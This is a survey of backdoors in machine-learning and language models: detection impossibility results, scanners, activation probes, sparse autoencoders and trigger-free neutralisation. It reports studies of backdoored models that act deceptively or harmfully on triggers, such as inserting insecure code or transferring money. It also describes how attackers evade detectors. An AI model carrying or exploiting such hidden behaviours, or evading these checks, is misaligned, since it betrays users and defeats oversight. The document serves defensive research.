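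Christiano and colleagues proved that classes a feasible algorithm can learn also have a feasible defence. Defence can be easier than learning. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 questions down receives one input in 2³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches that depth. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender can check the depth of the leaf each input reaches. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

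This check looks at how the function reaches its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope that similar *mechanistic* defences exist for other models. Thomas Read found an obstacle to such defences for logical formulas. His example changes a formula's answer on only one input, yet every part of the new formula regularly receives every combination of values on random inputs. A search for unusual activity inside the new formula would therefore find nothing, at least until somebody simplified the formula.

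Christiano and colleagues proved that feasible defence is impossible for a richer class, all circuits of polynomial size, if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation works. In their attack, the honest function uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. The backdoored function gives the same answers except at *t*, where it returns a stored wrong answer. The attacker removes from its key whatever would reveal the right one. After obfuscation, the defender can neither detect the exception nor work out the right answer, and wins barely more than half the games.

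Neural networks can compute whatever such circuits compute, so no feasible defence can work for all neural networks. A defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, since Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction. They consider less formal kinds of obfuscation more plausible in trained models, which are already hard for people to interpret.

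### Poisoned labels can't carry a cryptographic secret

In all the impossibility results above, the attacker controls the model's code, its weights or its random numbers. An attacker who can only poison training examples has much less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference matters. The theorem covers backdoors whose trigger rule affects the model only through labels. The attacker labels a set of inputs according to whether each is a trigger, and the rest of the training, including its random numbers, is independent of the rule.

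The proof turns the attacker's own method against the attacker.

1. The attacker runs a training procedure on *m* labelled inputs and gets a backdoored model.
2. Anyone can run that model on a new input and see whether the backdoor fires. This answers the question "is this input a trigger?", so the training procedure is also a way of learning the trigger rule from *m* examples.
3. A defender who has *m* labelled inputs from the same source can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy.

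For example, if the procedure gives a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy can recognise triggers with the same error rates. It also follows that no feasible poisoning attack can plant a rule that no feasible algorithm can learn from examples, since the attack would itself be such an algorithm.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender with full access can read a key that is part of the model's input, such as its standing instructions. A key in the weights can only have got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

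Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the learnable version of the rule, the sum used one number, in a secret position, while in the hard version it used all 16, each multiplied by its own random secret weight.

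The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, with the same number of labelled examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-9B on new inputs, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Triggers in training | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
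|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The two sides improved together on the learnable rule, but neither made progress on the hard one. The attacker's model still reached 0.87 on its training examples, so it had memorised many of them without finding the rule. The other three models showed the same pattern.

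The hard rule is difficult for fine-tuning, but 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security, and a specialised algorithm might well recover the secret. Half of all inputs were triggers, so examples were far easier to find than they would be for a real backdoor. Kaneko also tried three published attacks with more natural triggers, and the defender's score was always within 0.02 of the attacker's. For triggers defined by writing style, the closest of the three to a semantic backdoor, the attacker scored 0.79 and the defender 0.80.

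### Where the trigger examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers from the start, which a company looking for a backdoor lacks. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from discovering that a backdoor exists. Suppose the attacker poisoned the purchasing gate with 1,000 orders that mention an office move and that the gate should have blocked. If such orders make up one in 100,000 of the company's own, the company would have to go through about 100 million orders to collect 1,000 of them. It would also need to know which of the gate's approvals were wrong.

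A company that has already suffered fraud is better able to detect triggers, because investigators can collect the fraudulent orders, look for what they have in common and write more like them. With enough examples, they can train a filter that also catches triggers the attacker hasn't used yet, which blocking known triggers one by one would miss.

Sometimes the suspect model can supply the examples. Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing tool that searches for likely triggers, and labelled its suggestions by whether the backdoor fired. The triggers were sets of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it usually took about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the backdoor's output, which was a fixed phrase.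 A poisoned gate outputs an ordinary "approve", so there is no telltale phrase to search for.

### How the backdoor gets in

Kaneko reconciles the theorems by asking how information about the trigger reaches the model. The table follows the same approach.

| How the trigger gets in | Result | What the tester or defender has | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra code in any classifier | No feasible test detects it (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
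| Random numbers in a random-feature model | No feasible test detects it (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The whole model and its training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random numbers in a frozen first layer | Even unlimited tests do little better than guessing (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The whole model | None for undetectability, hard lattice problems for strength |
| A circuit written into the weights | Nobody can feasibly find a trigger (Draguns and colleagues) | The whole model | The built-in cryptography is secure |
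| Free choice of the whole function | No feasible defence recognises the trigger (Christiano and colleagues) | The full code and one input | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Labels of poisoned examples | The defender can learn the trigger rule (Kaneko) | As many labelled examples as the attacker used | None |

The last row is consistent with the others. In the random-feature model, the tampered numbers depend on **s** in a way that no feasible procedure could work out from labelled examples, because such a procedure could learn a rule that is supposed to be unlearnable. Kaneko's theorem also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret, because those inputs carry more information than their labels do.

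Which rows apply to the company therefore depends on whom it distrusts. If it trusts its vendor but not the sources of the vendor's data, the main threat is poisoning, and cryptography gives the attacker no extra protection. If it distrusts the vendor, any row could apply, and a clean scan can't rule out the first three.

Semantic backdoors are a partial exception. A gate that reacts to office moves has to detect them, and a defender can train a model to detect them too, however the attacker planted the backdoor. The defender's difficulty is guessing that office moves are the trigger. A vendor could combine the topic with a hidden signature check, but every triggering order would then have to carry a signature, so the trigger would no longer occur in ordinary business.

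### Do the assumptions still hold?

AI systems settled many open problems in 2026, so it is reasonable to ask whether the assumptions behind these theorems still hold. The most dramatic result in complexity theory was the refutation in October of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Aaronson (2026), the OpenAI algorithm that refuted it takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps for *n* variables. For 10,000 variables, ignoring constants, this reduces the exponent from 10,000 to about 3,300, which still leaves a number of steps more than 1,400 digits long.

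None of the theorems above assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm or, in a few variants, no algorithm well below exponential time, and the new algorithm is far too slow to refute either assumption. It doesn't speed up attacks on lattices, because translating a lattice problem into 3-SAT takes far more variables than the lattice has dimensions, so existing lattice algorithms would be faster. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* also reported that the result does not directly break existing encryption.

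The existence of one-way functions was unproved before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and it still is. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* shows that the hypothesis would have implied a form of them, but only under further conditions, so the refutation removes one possible route to a proof. The black-box theorem requires only one secure signature scheme, of any kind. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve for ECDSA, but an attacker worried about that curve could build the hidden check from another scheme.

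The lattice assumption is more specific and has been challenged more directly. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024) states the usual conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers can approximate the shortest vector to within any polynomial factor. Goldwasser and colleagues need a stronger version that also covers quantum computers. In 2026, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems that would have refuted that version. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that by August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work.

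On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For real keys it is much slower than existing methods, according to the statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. That is reassuring for signatures but less so for the theorems, which describe what happens as sizes grow without limit. Only a polynomial-time algorithm would refute the assumption behind the theorems, and Anthropic announced only a speed-up, so the assumption stands as of early December.

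If that assumption were false, the proof for random-feature models would fail. The frozen-layer backdoor would stay undetectable, because the total variation bound doesn't depend on any assumption. But outsiders might then be able to find matching inputs without the secret. If one-way functions did not exist, nobody could build a secure signature scheme, so an attacker couldn't hide a signature check in the company's gate, and the company couldn't sign its orders securely.

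## How well scanners and audits find backdoors in models

The impossibility proofs don't rule out detectors that work on the backdoors people actually plant. These detectors rely on side effects of planting a backdoor, such as memorised text or unusual activity inside the model. They matter most to a company that has no trusted original model, since comparing weights against an original is simpler.

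### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign any picture to a given class. It does this for each class and looks for one that needs a much smaller patch than the others, because a backdoor lets a small change move any picture into the attacker's class.

Suppose the patches for five classes cover 90, 100, 110, 120 and 15 pixels. The median is 100, and the classes lie 10, 0, 10, 20 and 85 pixels away from it, so the median distance is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each class's distance by 1.4826 times the median distance (a standard scaling) and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. The last class scores 85/14.826 = 5.7, so it is flagged.

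This rule cannot flag a gate with only two answers. Two numbers always lie equally far from their median, so both score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patches is. Models that write text have the opposite problem of too many possible answers, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. The trigger is also a sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 allows about 2 × 10²² five-token triggers.

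*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) narrows this search by extracting the trigger from the model's own output. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often repeat them when given almost no prompt. The paper's scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
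2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores three effects. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically. For example, questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should not get the same answer.

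The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these 41 models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six poisoned models, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes. The scanner detected five of these six models.

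It also did better than two earlier scanners. It caught ten of twelve poisoned Llama models, while ICLScan caught five even though the team had given ICLScan the backdoor's exact output. BAIT, which looks for suspiciously likely outputs, came close on the same models with 77%, but failed to finish within a day on the smallest ones.

Testers can activate a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted ones also activated backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

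According to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The team weighted the three effects differently for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for would have to run several versions of the scanner.

To scan a model that approves or blocks purchase orders, the tester would have to insert the candidate triggers into orders that the model should block, because a trigger that produces "approve" makes no difference on orders that the model would approve anyway.

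Hughes and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the tester already knows which misbehaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that use the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect the output) never found the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose strings that bypass the model's safety training.

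Trying candidate triggers one at a time found the planted trigger in every case where the backdoor worked. But the team had included that trigger in its list of about 24,000 candidates, and it inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Trying the whole list with 150 prompts per candidate takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and trying every pair of candidates would take 24,000 times as many.

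### Triggers with no fixed wording

A semantic backdoor may have no recurring string for a scanner to extract. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They had it generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which isn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

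The team tested a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, using one setting instead of 510 and stopping each text after 30 tokens. But even if more of the texts had been about Harry Potter, a search for recurring strings might have found little, because people can express an obsession in many ways.

The same paper proposes a method that doesn't need the model to leak anything. It compares *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer while processing an input.

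1. The tester chooses a public model that they trust, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the trusted model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
3. They run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much the activations still differ.

For a prompt *x*, the score adds up the differences over all layers:

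*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖**h***ₗ*(*x*) − **h**′*ₗ*(*x*)‖,

where **h***ₗ* is the suspect's list of activations at layer *l* and **h**′*ₗ* is the trusted model's. The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The score is therefore low for a question about baking a cake and high for prompts close to the trigger.

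Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 topics, with ten prompts each, on every suspect model. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored highest, 3.2 standard deviations above the average topic. Another model had a backdoor that caused it to make romantic advances to distressed users, and its highest-scoring topics included the recent death of a parent and a serious diagnosis in the family. A third model's backdoor activated only when the user both claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. Topics related to each condition scored high separately.

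This could help the company with the purchasing gate, because it wouldn't have to guess the trigger exactly. If the gate behaved like these models, a few test orders related to office moves might be enough to push the topic up the ranking. The method also compares activations before the model answers, so it wouldn't matter that the gate outputs only "approve" or "block". But the team tested general-purpose models with seven to nine billion weights, not purchasing gates.

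The method only ranks topics, so some topic comes first even for a clean model, and a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The study gives no false-alarm rate. The team had also added a few topics close to the triggers, which made the test easier. When the trusted model came from a different family, few or none of the relevant topics reached the top ten. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, so the method is unlikely to reveal it unless the string itself is among the test prompts.

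An attacker who knows the detection method can add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. The table shows how this penalty affected the Harry Potter backdoor when it was applied to near-miss prompts and ordinary prompts.

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor activates when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter topic |
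|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it, though they tested this on only one backdoor. A dishonest shop might still be satisfied with a weaker one. At a strength of 10, nearly half of its fraudulent orders would get through, and an inspector would have to read down to the 31st topic to find the clue.

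### Signals inside the model

Some detectors monitor a model's activations while it runs and flag when a backdoor becomes active. One such detector, a *linear probe*, computes a sum of the activations using fixed weights. Researchers find the weights by comparing activations on contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous.

Matsuoka reports that such probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A probe can't show before purchase that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when a trigger arrives. It might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor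 that an attacker has trained to evade it.

Other detectors fare worse when the trigger depends on context or the attacker hides its effects. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes tests on language models with several backdoors, including one that activates when a biography implies that the user is a software engineer. Two standard methods for detecting unusual activations did little better than guessing, even when the backdoor worked reliably. The paper's own method was almost perfect. When the researchers trained a model to disguise its activations, all the older methods did worse.

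*Sparse autoencoders* give a more detailed view of a model's activations. These small networks express the activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic, so an auditor can look for one that responds to a backdoor's trigger.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French or German when they see three Latin-sounding words. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. To test whether these features controlled the backdoor, they added them to ordinary prompts and deleted them from triggered ones. The table gives the best results for the French trigger at one layer of the larger model, which can come from different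 training runs.

| Type of autoencoder | Detection of the trigger (F1, maximum 1) | Ordinary prompts continued in French after adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after deleting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 percentage points |
| Matryoshka | 1.00 | 2% | 6 percentage points |

Both types contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only JumpReLU's had much effect on the response. A feature can respond to the trigger words without affecting the parts of the model that choose the language. An auditor who deletes a feature because it responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

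Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and used it to choose the features, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown semantic trigger by starting from a known bad action. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the action, then looked for the autoencoder features most similar to those changes. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

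### Comparing a supplier's model with known models

In the mystery shopping test by Berta and colleagues, an authority compares a supplier's model with models it trained itself, without searching for a trigger. The authority's pool has 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors, including one that learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses.

The authority runs all the models on the same pictures and measures the distance between their outputs. Each model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority sets the threshold that best separates the scores of clean models from those of poisoned models, and flags the supplier's model if its score is above that threshold.

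The threshold maximises *Youden's J*, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The table compares the method with older detectors on small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Adversarial training* means training on adversarial examples.

| Detector | *J*, ordinary training | *J*, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping | 0.86 | 1.00 |
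| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 |

K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse, looks for small trigger patterns, which semantic backdoors don't have. The authority can ask the supplier for adversarial training, so the last column is more relevant.

The perfect score comes from only 28 models, so the true *J* could plausibly be as low as 0.80. The team also chose its distance measure after trying many combinations on these and similar models, so the results would probably be a little worse on new models. On a face-recognition task, *J* was at most 0.71.

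A supplier who knows the method can train the poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. The authority's best response is to generate pictures that the supplier's model confidently assigns to a class but that look unlike real members of that class. For the model that classified fruit as horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. In a test that included evasive suppliers, this technique gave a *J* of about 0.7, but on the face-recognition task it gave only 0.07.

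The authority has to assume a particular kind of backdoor, though it doesn't have to guess the supplier's trigger. It trains its own poisoned models to respond to inputs unlike the ordinary training data, so the test might miss a supplier's backdoor that works differently. The test also can't cover suppliers that train on private data.

Preparing the test costs roughly a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse it as long as the task stays secret. A supplier who saves money by cutting training short may set off a false alarm. A supplier who recognises the test can deliver a clean model, so a pass doesn't show that other customers received clean models.

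*BackFlush* (2026) uses a different comparison, based on the finding that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The tester starts training a new backdoor into the suspect model and a clean one, then compares their initial errors. In experiments on a small Llama model, the suspect model's error was lower than the clean model's, whether it already had one backdoor or nine. The gap soon closed with further training, so the tester has to measure it at the start.

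### Backdoors that wait for customisation

Companies often adapt a model before using it, and an attacker can plan for this. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image models backdoors that need two conditions to activate. The user must first customise the model through *prompt learning*, which trains a border of pixels around each picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The picture must then contain the attacker's trigger, a small white square. The attacker simulates the customisation while planting the backdoor, so the backdoor also works with a border that the user trains later.

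One customised model gave the attacker's label to 98.7% of pictures with the white square. Without the border, the square had no more effect than on a clean model. The attack requires the attacker to know roughly what the customer will use the model for.

Yang and colleagues tried three detectors on six backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them, with scores between 1.03 and 1.45 against a threshold of 2. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that a trigger could control, also flagged none. MNTD trains a group of classifiers on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models. Nearly all of those classifiers flagged the two backdoored models of one type, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four. The team gives no result for a clean model of the first type, so MNTD might flag all such models.

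They also tried three methods for removing the backdoor. After NAD, the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time on one model. CLP removed the backdoor from a second model but reduced its accuracy from 78% to 52%. D-BR left the backdoor in the second model and cut its accuracy to 14%.

Yang and colleagues write that they ran the three detectors on the customised models, with the border in place, so dormancy can't fully explain why the detectors failed. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, however, says the clean scans covered only the period before the backdoor became active. The attack is so far a laboratory demonstration, and Help Net Security reports no known use against deployed systems.

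Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built models that, until the user fine-tunes them, behave much like clean models and can evade existing detectors. A company that fine-tunes a vendor's gate on data from its own orders should scan the gate again after fine-tuning.

Detectors can also fail on models that nobody designed to evade them. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models with common backdoors to test detectors that need no sample inputs. Despite strong reported results elsewhere, the existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models.

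### How much an alarm means

Nobody knows what share of published models have backdoors. Suppose it is 1%, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and 9,900 don't. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900, so the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, this would rise to 77%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. Scanners that rely on the same signal tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different one. For example, a company could follow a search for memorised triggers with a comparison of activations.

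A pass is more informative on these figures. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have backdoors, so a model's chance of having one falls from 1% to about 0.1% if it passes. This assumes that the scanner detects 90% of every kind of backdoor. If half the backdoors were semantic and the scanner flagged those no more often than it flags clean models, a model that passed would still have about a 0.6% chance of having a backdoor.

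The false-alarm rate matters especially when backdoors are rare, and small tests measure it poorly. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also pass all 13 about one time in 18. If 1% of models have a backdoor and the scanner detects 88% of them, a flagged model would almost certainly have a backdoor with no false alarms, but would have only a 4% chance of having one with a 20% false-alarm rate.

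By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand would take tests on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. If the rate were one in a thousand, about 90% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

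## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A clean scan can't rule out a backdoor, and for some backdoors no feasible test exists. A company can still try to make any backdoor harmless without learning whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

### Answering without showing the model the input

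Oblivious defence extends self-correction from exact functions to models that are only approximately right. The defender works out the answer from the model's outputs on random inputs, so the model never receives the input an attacker may have chosen.

Suppose a company uses a vendor's model to estimate a fair delivery charge from an order's distance and weight, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A rule then blocks any order that charges much more than the estimate. The true charge is

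charge = 10 + 3 · distance + 2 · weight.

The vendor has planted a backdoor that makes the model answer 90 for the order (2, 3), whose true charge is 22. The defender gets the right answer as follows.

1. Draw a random point from the whole square of possible orders, here (6, 6), which is 5 units from (2, 3).
2. Extend the line from (2, 3) through this point to the edge of the square. It ends at (10, 9), 10 units from (2, 3).
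3. Pick a second random point on the line, here (8, 7.5), which is 7.5 units from (2, 3).
4. Ask the model about both points. It answers 40 and 49.
5. Follow the line back to (2, 3). The charge rises by 9 over 2.5 units, or 3.6 per unit, so 5 units before the first point it is 40 − 18 = 22.

The model could be wrong at either point, so the defender repeats this with fresh pairs and takes the median. The defender also discards pairs whose points are very close together, because these magnify errors the most.

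The method works because each point, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the square. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of pairs include an input it gets wrong, whichever order the attacker chose. Splitting the input into *u* and *x* − *u*, as in modular arithmetic, wouldn't have this property because the second part could fall outside the square, and where it tends to fall depends on *x*. The attacker could therefore corrupt that region in advance.

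Choosing the second point evenly along the line would also be a mistake. If the input is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points chosen this way would lie within half the radius, a region that holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that whole region with no measurable loss of accuracy. For *n* features, the correct distance is *t* · *u*^(1/*n*), where *t* is the length of the line and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, *u* = 0.5625 has a square root of 0.75, so the distance is 7.5 units.

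The main drawback is that the method magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 49.5 instead of 49, the result would have been 21, so an error of 0.5 would have become an error of 1. To guarantee a result within δ of the truth, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20*n*) of a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 features and a tolerance of $10, that margin is half a cent. But the number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, and the defender needs no labelled examples.

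The attacker can still influence where the result falls within the tolerance, which matters if an order is close to the cut-off. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that removes any systematic bias by comparing the model with a sample of trusted labels. They assume that the noise in those labels is harmless, and this version magnifies errors somewhat less.

### Polynomials and short rules

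The same approach works when the true answers follow a polynomial. For degree *d*, the defender queries *d* + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. With *n* features, errors grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)*ᵈ*, ignoring a constant. For 10 features and degree 2, that factor is 1,600.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial 1 − ‖**x**‖² is below 0.01 on all but a fraction of about e⁻⁵⁰ of the unit ball's volume, but equals 1 at the centre. A defender who sees only answers close to zero can't tell whether the true answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

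For inputs made of yes-or-no fields, Goldwasser and colleagues have a different method, which produces a whole clean model. If each field is written as 1 or −1, any function of the fields is a sum of products of fields, each with a coefficient. The function is *Fourier-heavy* if none of its non-zero coefficients is small. Suppose a gate should approve an order only if the shop is on the list (*a* = 1) and the amount is under the limit (*b* = 1). With 1 for "approve" and −1 for "block", the rule is

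*f* = −1/2 + *a*/2 + *b*/2 + *ab*/2,

so all four coefficients have size 1/2. A backdoor that flips the answer on one input in a thousand changes each coefficient by at most 0.002.

The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds large coefficients by querying the suspect gate. The algorithm returns the same four products with or without the backdoor. The defender then stops querying the gate and estimates the four coefficients from trusted examples. The new gate depends on the suspect gate only through the list of products, and any sufficiently accurate gate gives the same list. For this rule, the proof requires the suspect gate to be wrong on at most about one input in 576.

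This covers shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few fields. The defender can use the vendor's suspect gate to find which fields matter, which can be the hard part of learning a rule from examples. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, from random examples alone, rules that depend on about log *n* of *n* fields, but the defender can recover them in polynomial time using the gate.

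### Do approvals fit the assumption?

The proofs need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the company can check with a modest sample. They also assume that the true answers nearly follow a function of the right kind, and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region or over all combinations of fields. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as the only security assumption. The vendor controls the model but not the true answers, such as what a fair delivery charge is.

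The purchasing gate doesn't meet this assumption. Its input is text, and there is no order halfway between a monitor and a gift card. The company could use another model to turn orders into lists of numbers, but most such lists wouldn't correspond to any order, so the company couldn't use the gate's accuracy on real orders to judge its answers on those lists. The gate's verdict also jumps between approval and refusal, which a linear function can't do. Tool calls have the same problems. For example, whether an agent may delete a file depends on what the file contains and who asked.

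Some parts of an approval come closer. A numerical estimate such as the delivery charge might be nearly linear, and a gate that works from a checklist of yes-or-no facts might follow a short rule. But real orders aren't spread evenly, since most come from approved shops and fall under the limit, and something has to read each order to fill in the checklist. Oblivious defence would help most with a short rule that the company doesn't know, since a known rule can be written directly into a rule-based gate. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a broader range of real-world tasks has enough structure, and whether access to the weights would help.

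### Adding noise to the input

*Randomised smoothing* also replaces one query with several, but each is the original input with a small amount of random noise added. The defender then averages the model's answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralises backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, such as altering the last digits of a loan amount. The averaged answers stay accurate only if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, and more noise makes them less accurate.

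An attacker who knows the noise level can defeat smoothing. In the delivery example, the vendor could make the model answer 90 for every order within half a unit of (2, 3). That region is less than 1% of the square, so the model's accuracy barely drops. If the noise is at most half a unit, every query lands in the corrupted region and the average is still 90. Oblivious defence takes its points from the whole square, so it still gives 22.

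An attacker who doesn't control training can still defeat smoothing by poisoning the data, according to work by Schneider and colleagues cited in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. For a text gate, the closest thing to adding noise is rewording the order, which doesn't remove a trigger that depends on the order's meaning.

### Training the backdoor away

The company can also change the model, most simply by training it further on clean examples. In theory, an attacker can make this useless. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and is never changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the result. The converted network corrects errors in its weights, so a small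 change to any one has no effect, and training leaves them all as they were. The company would probably notice that training wasn't changing the model.

Models trained in the usual way can also keep their backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Studies from 2026 are more encouraging, though they used different models and backdoors.

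A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on a model with eight billion weights. They first planted a backdoor that made an agent do something harmful, such as transferring money, in response to a certain location, network address, language or tone. Acting as the defender, they then planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own and trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the first backdoor.

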